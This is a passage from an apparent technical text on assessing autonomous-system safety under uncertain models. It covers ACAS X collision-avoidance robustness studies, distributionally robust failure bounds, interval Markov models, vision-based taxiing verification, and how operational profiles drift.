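The difference can be even smaller in a full simulation. In one of the prototype's encounters, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb. On board, the system only looks up such costs in a stored table, which takes less than a millisecond.

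### Changing how the intruder moves

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010), also from Lincoln Laboratory, raises the concern that an inaccurate model could make the deployed system vulnerable. The 2011 report investigates this in detail. Every second, the prototype's model draws each aircraft's vertical acceleration from a normal distribution. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos designed one version for a standard deviation of 8 ft/s² and tested it in simulations with standard deviations from 0 to 15 ft/s², running a million encounters for each.

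The prototype alerted least often when the simulated value matched the design value. Near-collisions increased when the aircraft moved more erratically than the model assumed, but the prototype still did better than TCAS. In another test, the simulated value stayed at 8 ft/s² while the design value varied. Assuming more erratic motion produced more alerts and fewer near-collisions. The number of near-collisions was already close to its minimum when the two values matched, so overestimating the randomness for this parameter mainly adds alerts.

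These tests changed a number in the model but kept its structure. For a harder test, the researchers used the encounter model based on nine months of radar data, which has a quite different structure. They also tried robust dynamic programming, which assigns each action its highest expected cost under any of several models. In the example above, a designer who could not decide between 2% and 10% would compare the two costs calculated at 10%, and the system would issue the advisory. The researchers used three models, with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s².

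| Logic | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1,130 | 92.9% |
| Prototype using one model | 88 | 93.2% |
| Robust prototype | 30 | 96.3% |
| Robust prototype with alerts ten times as costly | 290 | 83.1% |

The robust version had about a third as many near-collisions as the ordinary one but issued about three more alerts per 100 encounters. The comparison with TCAS makes the ordinary prototype look slightly better than it is, because its figure of 88 is the lowest among versions designed for different levels of randomness. The researchers in effect used the evaluation model to choose that version.

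The prototype's advantage over TCAS also depends on the test. A later version, tested with perfect sensors on randomly accelerating aircraft much like those in its design model, had 1 near-collision per million encounters, compared with 61 for TCAS. On radar-based encounters, it had about 61 per million and TCAS about 154, so TCAS's rate was only 2.5 times the prototype's, down from about 60 times. Part of this drop came from the designers' decision to make the penalty for alerts ten times as large for the radar-based test, where the prototype alerted in 12% of encounters and TCAS in 47%. TCAS's rate in this test was also far below the 1,130 per 100,000 in the table, although the table's test drew on the radar-based model too. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret, and systems can be meaningfully compared only within the same test.

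An average over a million encounters can hide situations in which a modelling error is dangerous. To find these situations, the researchers used dynamic programming again, but kept the prototype's decisions fixed and calculated the near-collision probability from every state. This calculation can use transition probabilities from a different model than the one used for the design. It took eight seconds, whereas ordinary simulation, at one minute per state, would take about 17 years.

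### Changing the pilots and the sensors

The original prototype was designed for pilots who respond exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, compares it with versions designed for pilots whose delays vary around the same averages. These versions use two pilot models, which differ in whether a pilot who does not respond at once to a changed advisory temporarily follows no advisory or continues with the old one. The table gives near-collisions per million encounters, based on half a million radar-based encounters in each case.

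| Simulated pilots | Designed for exact delays | Designed for variable delays | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact delays | 58 | 59 | 113 |
| Variable delays, old advisory dropped | 140 | 72 | 269 |
| Variable delays, old advisory continued | 93 | 65 | 206 |

The version designed for exact delays had 142% more near-collisions when pilots dropped old advisories, and 61% more when they continued with them. These increases partly reflect the less predictable pilots, who make any system less effective. TCAS's near-collisions rose by 138% and 82% in the same two cases. Comparing the two designs with the same pilots better measures the effect of the wrong model. With pilots who drop old advisories, the version designed for exact delays had about twice as many near-collisions as the other design (140 compared with 72).

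In tests with exact delays, designing for variable pilots made no difference to safety beyond the simulation error and raised the alert rate only slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9% of encounters. An assessor who ran only those tests would have had no reason to prefer the design for variable pilots.

The table shows how sensitive the designs are to late responses, but none of the models includes a pilot who manoeuvres against the advisory. That happened over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, when one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS, and two aircraft collided.

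The prototype also depends on a model of its sensors. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 50 feet in the distance to the intruder and 10 degrees in its direction, then varied the direction error from 0 to 15 degrees. TCAS was hardly affected, because it uses direction only to suppress alerts when the aircraft will pass far apart. The prototype uses direction to predict whether the aircraft will meet. In head-on encounters, large errors caused it to estimate the intruder's heading wrongly and sometimes fail to alert when there was a serious threat. In radar-based encounters, the effect was small and the prototype still did better than TCAS.

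A simpler version of the prototype ignored direction and used only distance and closing speed. In radar-based encounters with normal sensor errors, it had 34 near-collisions per million, compared with 70 for the full version, but it alerted in 39% of encounters instead of 20%. Using more information made the system alert less often and depend more on the sensor model.

### Why the design model is a poor test

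These studies suggest that whenever engineers optimize a system on an assumed distribution, they should also evaluate it on models that differ in plausible ways, and report the full spread of results next to the result on the design model. The sensitivity analysis described earlier varies the assumptions for a fixed system, but here engineers also vary the assumptions behind the design to see whether another version would cope better.

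If engineers use the same model to design a system and to test it, the test repeats any mistake the model introduced into the design. Suppose the intruder in the earlier example levels off 10% of the time, but the designers assume 2%, so the system stays silent. In simulations with the 2% model, silence has a cost of 0.0089 and an alert has a higher cost, which appears to confirm the design. In the real airspace, the cost is 0.0245 for silence and 0.0148 for an alert.

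A separate evaluation model can lose its independence as developers repeatedly tune a system against it. Katz and colleagues report that developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulated evaluations and changes to the system. Each time they adjust the costs or alerts in response to an encounter model, they fit the design more closely to that model. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, therefore argues that certifying authorities need models of encounters, sensors and pilots that differ from those that guided development.

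Stroeve tested the usual treatment of altitude errors. Many validation studies simulate an encounter with perfect sensors and then add a random altitude error to the final separation, which leaves out the effect that errors can have on the advisories issued during the encounter. In one ACAS Xa encounter without sensor errors, the system advised a descending pilot to maintain the descent and then to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. With sensor errors, it sometimes advised the pilot to descend faster instead of climbing, which led to a near-collision.

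To measure the effect, Stroeve simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters in which the altitude errors influenced every decision. The usual method gave fewer near-collisions than these simulations, except on straight flight paths, where both gave almost none. When the aircraft made only horizontal turns, the simulations gave 5.6% more near-collisions than the usual method for TCAS and 63% more for ACAS Xa. When only their vertical speeds changed, the increases were 8% and 20%.

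Stroeve suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the usual method. The 63% figure is weak evidence for this, because ACAS Xa started with a much lower risk than TCAS in turning encounters, so a small absolute increase looks large as a percentage. The encounters with changing vertical speeds are better evidence, because in those sensor errors also added more absolute risk for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. But the study did not retrain ACAS Xa under different assumptions, which would test this explanation directly.

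Pilot behaviour had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Stroeve varied whether, how quickly and how strongly pilots responded. A late response could be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the aircraft nearly collided because the other aircraft had already reversed direction. A study that models pilots only as responding normally or not at all would miss this case. Stroeve's encounters were not weighted by how often they occur, so the results show which assumptions matter but do not estimate the risk in real airspace.

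### A proof that treats the intruder as an adversary

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) needs no distribution of intruder behaviour. Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. This paper treats the encounter as a game. The pilot receives an advisory and chooses an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do. The intruder then chooses its own acceleration within a fixed limit, both aircraft move according to equations of motion, and the process repeats.

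The researchers define safe regions, which are combinations of positions, speeds and advisories, and prove that from anywhere inside them the pilot has some manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. They checked the proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

The guarantee holds only if the encounter starts inside a safe region and the pilot follows the advisory with a suitable manoeuvre. The limits on both aircraft's accelerations must also allow the pilot to overcome the intruder's worst manoeuvre. The equations use exact positions and speeds, so a sensor error could cause the system to classify an aircraft as inside a safe region when it is not.

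The result also does not prove that ACAS X itself always gives a safe advisory. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the system's main table directly, because that would mean checking at least half a trillion cases. Engineers can instead check whether a particular advisory keeps the aircraft inside a safe region.

Protecting against the worst case requires earlier alerts. Without response delays or limits on climb rate, a pilot who accelerates upwards at $g/3$ gains 100 feet on an intruder in level flight in about 4.3 seconds. If the intruder follows at $g/4$, the relative acceleration is only $g/12$ and the same gain takes about 8.6 seconds. A system that always allowed for this would also alert more often, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that excessive alerts make pilots less likely to comply. As with the driving rules described earlier, the collision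 rate still depends on how often the assumptions fail, which happens here when an intruder exceeds the assumed limit or an encounter begins outside the safe regions.

### Where certification stands

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, a system whose alerts come from an optimized table. Katz and colleagues list published international standards for it and an FAA order on how manufacturers can comply with them. Acceptance relied on simulations, independent evaluations and flight tests. Developers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools, then operated the system across the United States for nine months. These flights revealed problems with the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft, but they could not measure the collision rate.

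An outside assessor cannot fully examine the assumptions behind the table. Stroeve points out that the published standard for ACAS Xa contains hundreds of algorithms but omits the probabilistic model and the costs that produced the table. The assessor can test the finished system on other models but cannot repeat the optimization with different assumptions.

ACAS X is still being adopted. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators permit it in commercial airspace. When the article was published, a year after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, a US bill requiring the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X had not yet become law. An FAA official told investigators that both TCAS and ACAS Xa would have given only a traffic alert before the collision, because at low altitude they suppress instructions to climb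 or descend.

Standards for uncrewed aircraft are less settled. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics, which develops autonomous aircraft, said the FAA was still finalizing certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other traffic. The company had just completed flight tests for the FAA around a California airport. The tests confirmed that ACAS X behaves differently near airports than en route. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the company has given the data to the committees that write the technical standards.

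## Bounding the failure probability over a set of distributions

The Lincoln Laboratory engineers tested their collision avoidance designs on a few alternative models. A developer can instead describe a whole set of distributions that might be true, called an ambiguity set, and calculate the highest failure probability that any of them gives. If $F$ is the set of scenarios in which the system fails and $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set, this worst case is

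$$\theta^{*} = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} Q(F)$$

where $Q(F)$ is the failure probability under the distribution $Q$, and the supremum (sup) is the lowest ceiling on those probabilities. As long as the real distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the real failure probability cannot exceed $\theta^{*}$.

In the simple case of the icy-road vehicle, the distributions whose icy share lies within the assessor's confidence interval form an ambiguity set. The worst of them has 1.8% of trips on ice, the upper end of the interval. Most operational profiles have too many dimensions for this approach, so researchers usually choose a measure of distance and include every distribution within some radius of the assumed one.

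### Total variation, relative entropy and frequency limits

Suppose the assumed distribution $\hat P$ gives a failure probability of one in a million, so $\hat P(F) = 10^{-6}$.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is at most 0.001, then

$$Q(F) \le 10^{-6} + 0.001 = 0.001001$$

or about 1 in 1,000. A distribution reaches this bound by taking 0.1% of the probability away from safe scenarios and putting all of it on failures. The original estimate hardly matters. An estimate of one in a billion would also give a bound of about 0.001.

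Relative entropy depends on the ratio between the two densities:

$$D(Q\,\|\,\hat P) = \int q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{\hat p(x)}\,dx$$

Making a rare scenario hundreds of times as common therefore uses up more of the allowance than moving the same amount of probability between common scenarios. The cheapest way to raise the failure probability to $\theta$ is to multiply the frequency of every failing scenario by one factor and that of every safe scenario by another. With a limit of 0.001, the worst case satisfies

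$$\theta\ln\frac{\theta}{10^{-6}} + (1-\theta)\ln\frac{1-\theta}{1-10^{-6}} = 0.001$$

which gives $\theta \approx 0.00023$, or 2.3 in 10,000. The direction matters, because relative entropy is not symmetric. A limit of 0.001 on $D(\hat P\,\|\,Q)$ would give a bound of about 0.001, much like total variation.

A developer can also limit the frequencies directly. If no scenario is more than three times as frequent as assumed, then $q(x) \le 3\hat p(x)$ everywhere and

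$$Q(F) \le 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

This bound stays close to the estimate because the limit applies directly to the failing scenarios. To justify that limit, however, the developer needs evidence of how often those scenarios occur, and they have the fewest records.

Limiting each scenario's probability to a multiple of its assumed probability also excludes any scenario assumed to have zero probability. Limiting relative entropy from the estimate has the same drawback. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), which addresses planning for rare failures, argues that an ambiguity set must at least include distributions that give the rare events some probability. It uses Wasserstein distance, which allows this.

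### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is, in its basic form, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The developer first has to define the distance between two scenarios, for example by deciding how many metres of difference in gap count as much as a 1 m/s difference in closing speed.

A bound on the failure probability follows in three steps. Suppose the Wasserstein distance between $\hat P$ and $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Then each scenario $X$ from the assumed distribution can be paired with a scenario $Y$ from $Q$ so that the average distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$. (If no plan is exactly optimal, one can come as close as desired.) If $Y$ is a failure, either $X$ was already within a distance $r$ of the failure region or the pair is more than $r$ apart. By Markov's inequality, at most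 a fraction $\varepsilon/r$ of pairs can be that far apart, because otherwise their average distance would exceed $\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$Q(F) \le \hat P(\text{within } r \text{ of failure}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{r}$$

This holds for every positive $r$, so the developer can choose the value that gives the lowest bound.

For example, suppose the danger of a scenario depends on one normally distributed parameter, and the vehicle fails when that parameter is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The assumed failure probability is again one in a million. Suppose also that $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 standard deviations. With $r = 1.2$, the probability of coming within $r$ of failure is about 0.00019 and $\varepsilon/r$ is about 0.00083, so the bound is 0.00102. The exact worst case, found by moving the scenarios closest to failure into the failure region until the average shift reaches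 $\varepsilon$, is about 0.00076, or 760 times the assumed probability.

The bound becomes looser relative to the assumed failure probability as failures become rarer. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, prove this for normally distributed parameters and a version of the distance based on average squared movement. If the failure region lies at a distance $r$ from the centre of the distribution and the radius is $\delta$, the worst-case probability eventually falls no faster than $\delta^2/r^2$ as $r$ grows, while the assumed probability falls exponentially. Moving a small fraction of the probability from the centre to the failure region is enough to achieve that rate.

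In one of their examples, the radius is 0.001. As the nearest point of a wedge-shaped failure region moves from 2 to 5 standard deviations away, the worst-case probability falls from 2.4 in 1,000 to 3.1 in a million. The probability under the assumed distribution, calculated from the same definitions, falls from about 1.3 in 1,000 to 8.5 in a billion. The ratio of the worst-case probability to this one grows from about 1.8 to 360.

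Ahn and colleagues also show how to compute the worst-case failure probability by simulation. It equals the probability of an enlarged failure region under the assumed distribution, and they estimate it with importance sampling. For the most distant failure region in the example, importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 220,000 compared with ordinary Monte Carlo. Their proof requires the failure region to be convex, meaning that every scenario on a straight line between two failures is also a failure. The failure region of a driving system may not be convex.

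### Why covering sampling error can make the bound useless

If the radius is just large enough that the set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the resulting bound is usually too high to be useful for rare failures.

Suppose a developer has $N$ independent records, none of them in the failure region. If the true probability of that region were just below $3/N$, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no such records. A method whose set of distributions must include the true one at least 95% of the time, whatever the true one is, therefore cannot rule out a failure probability near $3/N$, regardless of the distance used to define the set. With 2,900 recorded cut-ins, this limit is about 1 in 1,000. To lower it to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million records, which is also the number of failure-free trips that mile-based testing requires.

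A Wasserstein set can give a much worse bound than this limit. If 2,900 records come from a normal distribution, the distance between the records and the distribution averages about 0.024 standard deviations. In the example above, a radius of that size raises the worst case from one in a million to about 1.1%. The problem grows with the number of parameters. For four parameters, standard theory implies that halving the distance between the records and the true distribution takes about 16 times as many records.

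The radius has to cover errors anywhere in the distribution, including in ordinary traffic, where they have little effect on the failure probability. The worst case assumes that all of this error creates failures. A radius large enough to cover slight errors in thousands of harmless cut-ins therefore also allows a few cut-ins to be moved into the failure region.

### Knowledge that can justify a smaller set

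To lower the worst-case failure probability, a developer has to add knowledge that the records do not contain. For example, the developer can use a limit on how far any single scenario can be from its recorded value. If a sensor misstates the danger parameter by at most 0.1 standard deviations, the term $\varepsilon/r$ disappears and only scenarios within 0.1 of the failure region can become failures. The worst case is then 1.6 in a million, even though the radius is 100 times as large as in the earlier example. This set of distributions covers measurement error but not kinds of behaviour that the records missed.

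*Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) allows the probabilities of ordinary events to vary within a radius of their estimates and puts explicit bounds on the probabilities of rare events. For the icy-road vehicle, a developer might estimate the frequency of routine conditions from trip logs and set an upper limit on the probability of ice from decades of weather records. If that limit were 3%, the worst case would be 3.1 failures per million trips, however uncertain the split between sun and cloud.

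Knowing something about the shape of the tail may not lower the bound much. Suppose an expert is sure that larger deviations are always less common than smaller ones, that none exceeds eight standard deviations, and that at most 0.27% exceed three. A distribution that is almost flat between three and eight meets these conditions. About 65% of its deviations above three also exceed 4.75, which gives a failure probability of 0.18%. Without the assumption about shape, the bound would be 0.27%.

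The developer can also calculate how wrong the assumed distribution could be before the system exceeds a permitted failure probability. The last column of this table gives the result for a limit of 2 in a million. The rows for displacement use the normal distribution from the example.

| What the set limits | Limit | Worst case per million | Limit that keeps the worst case at 2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
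| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.000001 |
| Relative entropy from the estimate | 0.001 | 226 | 0.0000004 |
| Frequency of any scenario | 3 times the assumed value | 3 | 2 times the assumed value |
| Average displacement (Wasserstein) | 0.001 standard deviations | 760 | 0.00000008 standard deviations |
| Largest displacement | 0.1 standard deviations | 1.6 | 0.14 standard deviations |

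No data set of realistic size could establish the tiny limits on total variation, relative entropy or average displacement. A developer might be able to defend a factor of two in frequency or a maximum measurement error, because domain experts can compare these limits with weather statistics or a sensor's specifications.

### Markov models with interval probabilities

A failure often develops over many steps, each with its own uncertain probabilities. A Markov model represents these steps as transitions between states and gives each transition a probability. An interval Markov model instead gives each transition a range of probabilities, which analysts can take from confidence intervals. The ambiguity set contains every choice of probabilities within those ranges for which the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to one.

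The worst case comes from the robust dynamic programming that the Lincoln Laboratory engineers tried on the ACAS X prototype, with ranges of probabilities in place of three separate models. Let $V_k(s)$ be the worst-case probability of failure within $k$ steps from state $s$. For a system that can choose between actions $a$,

$$V_k(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

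where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the permitted transition probabilities. The system picks the action with the lowest worst case. To assess a finished design, the analyst fixes its actions and only calculates the maximum.

That maximum is easy to find. The analyst starts with the lowest permitted probability for every transition and gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose a car may next be on a clear road, close behind another vehicle or in a collision, with later failure probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 1. The intervals are 0.92 to 0.98 for the clear road, 0.02 to 0.07 for close following and 0.0005 to 0.002 for a collision. The lower limits add up to 0.9405, leaving 0.0595 to distribute. The collision takes 0.0015 of this, close following takes 0.05 and the clear road gets the remaining 0.008. The worst case is

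$$0.002 \times 1 + 0.07 \times 0.02 + 0.928 \times 0 = 0.0034$$

compared with about 0.002 for estimates of 0.95, 0.049 and 0.001. Value iteration repeats this calculation for every state, working backwards from the end of the period or continuing until the values settle.

*A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) describes the same idea as a game for systems with continuous states. A controller tries to keep the system safe, and an imaginary opponent sees its action before choosing the worst distribution of disturbances. Letting the opponent choose again at every step adds caution if the real distribution is unknown but constant, because the calculation may combine distributions that could not all be true at once.

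### Avoiding an intruder whose behaviour is uncertain

*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) applies interval probabilities to a simplified aircraft collision avoidance problem with 476,009 states. The system chooses accelerations in two dimensions to reach a target while keeping 400 feet from an intruder, whose position it observes only to within 300 feet. The pilot responds with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. The paper tests three intervals for the probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction: 0.2 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6.

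Finding the best policy is much harder than in the calculation above because the system cannot observe its state exactly. The researchers' algorithm searches for a good policy and then checks it against every permitted probability. The policy may not be the best possible, but its calculated worst case is valid for the model.

The paper gives success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 for the three intervals, in order from widest to narrowest. The order is probably reversed. A policy's guarantee for every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 also holds between 0.4 and 0.6, so the narrowest interval should have the best guarantee. Whichever order is correct, the researchers found that the policy designed for the narrowest interval guaranteed a success probability of only 0.55 over the widest interval, which is lower than all three figures.

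They also modelled a spacecraft that changes orbit to avoid other objects. Sensing and manoeuvres succeeded with a probability known only to lie between 0.50 and 0.95. When they used this interval model to test policies designed for single estimated probabilities, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often such policies would fail in practice.

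### Verifying a camera-guided aircraft

The uncertain probabilities may also describe how well a system perceives its surroundings. In an experimental system that Boeing has been developing to steer aircraft along taxiways, a neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates to avoid modelling them in detail.

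They divided distance into five classes and heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions. Of the 1,972 images taken with the aircraft pointing right, the network classified 1,017 correctly, 744 as straight and 211 as pointing left. The estimated probability of mistaking right for left is therefore 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.3% to 12.1%. They put these error rates into a Markov model with a simple controller and simplified aircraft motion, and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

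For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight along it, their published model and point estimates give probabilities of about 0.9% for leaving the taxiway and 1.7% for turning too far over three control decisions. Most of the excessive turns happen when the network mistakes a right-pointing aircraft for a left-pointing one and the controller turns it further right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT to turn the image counts into confidence intervals for the safety results. FACT did not finish within two hours on longer sequences, although the calculation with point estimates took less than a tenth of a second for a much longer sequence. To make even the short sequences manageable, they removed any perception error that never appeared in the images. For example, the network mistook none of the 2,101 left-pointing images for right-pointing ones, but that error could still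 have a probability of up to about 0.14% at 95% confidence. Including such errors barely changed the interval in one case that they could check, but with a target failure probability of one in a million, these errors could largely determine the result.

The study also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard rejected 18% of the images, raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%, reduced the calculated probability of failure and narrowed the intervals.

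These intervals account for the limited number of images, but assume that the images are independent and represent the conditions of use. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The combined accuracy would be 87.5% if one image in ten were dark and 72.6% if half were. Collecting more images in the same proportions would narrow the interval around the combined accuracy, but that figure would still be wrong for a night shift, when a larger share of images would be dark.

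Watson and colleagues build a separate model for each lighting condition and derive a bound on the failure probability that holds for any sequence of conditions, so they need not estimate how often it is dark. The bound has to allow for a journey made entirely in the dark, even if such journeys are rare. Each model also draws the perception error at each step independently of the previous one, but glare that causes an error in one image may well cause an error in the next.

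*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) puts confidence intervals for perception errors into an interval Markov model. A model checker then finds the worst probabilities within those intervals. The result is a guarantee, with a stated confidence in the data, that the system is safe with at least a stated probability. Wider intervals give a weaker safety guarantee but are more likely to remain valid in a new environment.

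To assess that validity, Peper and colleagues collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that its error rates lie within the old intervals. They recommend summarising these probabilities by their median, because states with few records can have very low values. But the median can be high even if nearly half the states fail the check, and these could include the dangerous states. Taking the lowest value is stricter but does not give the probability that all the intervals hold. If there are 100 independent states, each with a probability of 99%, the probability that all the intervals hold is about 37%.

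### A safety filter that uses Wasserstein sets

The methods described so far assess a system or design its policy in advance. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an ambiguity set while the vehicle is moving. Its safety filter, DRS-gatekeeper, keeps a high-performance controller running for as long as it can, then switches to a cautious backup controller.

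At each update, the filter considers several possible switching times. For each one, it runs hundreds or thousands of simulations with disturbances drawn from the assumed distribution, counts those that fail or come too close to failure, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the probability of either outcome. It then chooses the latest switching time with an acceptable limit. If no option qualifies, it keeps the previous switching time.

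The required margin comes from a Wasserstein set that limits the largest displacement instead of the average. Let $H$ be the safety margin in a simulated future, with negative values meaning failure, and let $\beta$ be the largest permitted displacement of the disturbances. If a unit change in the disturbances can change $H$ by at most $L$, then

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} Q(H < 0) \le \hat P(H \le L\beta)$$

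A future with a margin greater than $L\beta$ stays safe under any permitted displacement. The filter can therefore cover every distribution in the set by sampling only from the assumed one.

The researchers tested the filter in simulation on three vehicles. The simplest, a Dubins vehicle (a basic model that moves forward and steers), had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. From 25 random starting points, the filter kept it safe in 96% of runs, compared with 4% to 28% for four other methods. For two of those methods, the researchers counted a failure to find a solution as unsafe. The vehicle took an average of 7.5 seconds to reach the goal with the filter. With the original gatekeeper, which does not account for random disturbances, it took 6.5 seconds but was safe in only 16% of runs.

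The other tests compared a controller with and without the filter. A racing car attempted half a lap of the Barcelona circuit 50 times, with disturbances based on recorded errors in its motion model. The filter raised the success rate from 76% to 92% and reduced the average speed from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s. An F-16 also made 50 attempts to fly through a narrow canyon in turbulence. With the filter, its success rate rose from 40% to 88%, its average speed fell from 200 to 194 m/s, and it flew about 21 metres higher.

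A larger radius made the Dubins vehicle slower. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the success rate from 92% to 96%, a difference of one run in 25. The average time to the goal rose from 7.52 to 7.64 seconds. At $\beta = 0.5$, the success rate was still 96%, but the journey took 10.1 seconds and the vehicle used its backup controller 33% of the time. The high success rate at the smallest radius suggests that much of the benefit came from simulating random disturbances and having a backup controller. The racing and F-16 tests do not separate those benefits from the effect of the ambiguity set.

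The guarantee also depends on conditions that the tests only partly met. In the Dubins test, the researchers knew the correct radius because they had created the assumed distribution by moving each true disturbance by that amount. They say users can tune the radius when it is unknown, but a set with a tuned radius may not contain the real distribution. For the racing car and the F-16, they had no formally verified backup controller and used fixed values of $L$. The F-16 failed in 12% of runs, although the permitted failure probability was set to 5%. That limit applies to each decision, so failures over a whole flight could be more common even if all the assumptions were met.

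The filter is also far from certifying very rare failures. In the main Dubins test, each switching time had 1,000 simulations, so even if none failed, the upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be about 0.6%. Lowering that limit to one in a million with the same method would take about 6 million simulations for each of the 50 switching times at every update.

### Excessive caution and the choice of set

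One objection to ambiguity sets is that these bounds can far exceed the original estimates. In *DRO-EDL-MPC*, Ham and Ahn (2025) argue that sets with a fixed radius often make an automated vehicle overly cautious even when its perception is reliable. They instead adjust the set using a neural network's estimate of the uncertainty in an obstacle's position. In simulations with stationary obstacles, the vehicle drove less cautiously when the estimated uncertainty was low. But their set contains only normal distributions, so it leaves out the heavy tails that can matter most for rare failures. The set would also be too small if the network gave a wrong position with low estimated uncertainty.

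*Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) adjusts the radius of the set to another road user's observed behaviour. Its controller compares predicted and measured movements and enlarges the set when they differ greatly. This reduced collisions in driving simulations. The method works well for a driver who is already behaving erratically, but it does not enlarge the set before a previously predictable driver suddenly swerves.

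Missing information makes some caution necessary. Yang explains that a method that uses only the possible range of a disturbance tends to be cautious, while one that uses a full distribution can perform better but may be unsafe if the distribution is wrong. An ambiguity set lies between the two. If the bound seems absurdly high, the developer can examine the distribution that produces it. If that distribution requires thousands of drivers to brake at exactly the most dangerous moment, the developer can look for evidence to exclude it and recalculate the bound. Without such evidence, the high bound fairly reflects how little the data establish about rare failures.

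A more basic objection is that the ambiguity set is itself an assumption, since the guarantee fails if the real distribution lies outside it. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) accepts that choosing the set is a modelling decision, and describes each set as a stress test for a particular kind of change in the tail. A displacement-based set tests for inaccurate measurements, while a set based on a frequency limit tests for scenarios that occur more often than expected, so neither can replace the other. Assessors face the same difficulty when they use sets of priors to allow for doubt about their own beliefs.

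The claim that no scenario is more than three times as common as assumed is weaker than the claim that the assumed frequencies are exactly right, and a reviewer can test it by looking for a counterexample. If records show that hard braking is five times as common as assumed on one route, the limit is wrong for that route. A total variation radius of 0.001 is harder to challenge this way, because few reviewers could say what traffic would look like at a distance of 0.002 from the estimated distribution.

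## Checking the assumed environment against what happens on the road

An ambiguity set supports a safety claim only while the real operational profile stays inside it, and profiles change over time. Before release, a developer can compare the simulator's failure rate with the rate on the road. Once the vehicles are in service, the operator can monitor whether the assumptions behind the safety calculation still hold, count how often each scenario category occurs, and recompute the risk when the mix of conditions changes.

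### How an operational profile goes out of date

Expansion into new places is the easiest change to foresee. Until November 2025, California let Waymo run its robotaxis in the north of the state only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August 2026. A new city has its own weather, road layouts and driving habits, and the operator starts with little data from its own cars there. The average conditions the fleet meets also depend on how many cars serve each city, so moving cars between cities changes the average even if conditions in each city stay the same.

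Because conditions change with the seasons, a profile can match the yearly average but be wrong in every month. If the icy-road vehicle makes 1% of its yearly trips on ice, all in January and February, then about 6% of its trips in those months are icy. Its failure rate in those months is about 6.1 per million trips, compared with 1.1 over the whole year. An operator who checks the profile in July should compare the observed conditions with those the developer expected for July.

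A software update can also change the profile, even if the car handles every scenario as before. For example, a route planner that favours freeways takes the car through more high-speed merges and past fewer pedestrians. Pedestrians may also step out more readily as they learn that the cars give way, like the drivers mentioned earlier who learn to cut in. This effect may grow as driverless cars become more common.

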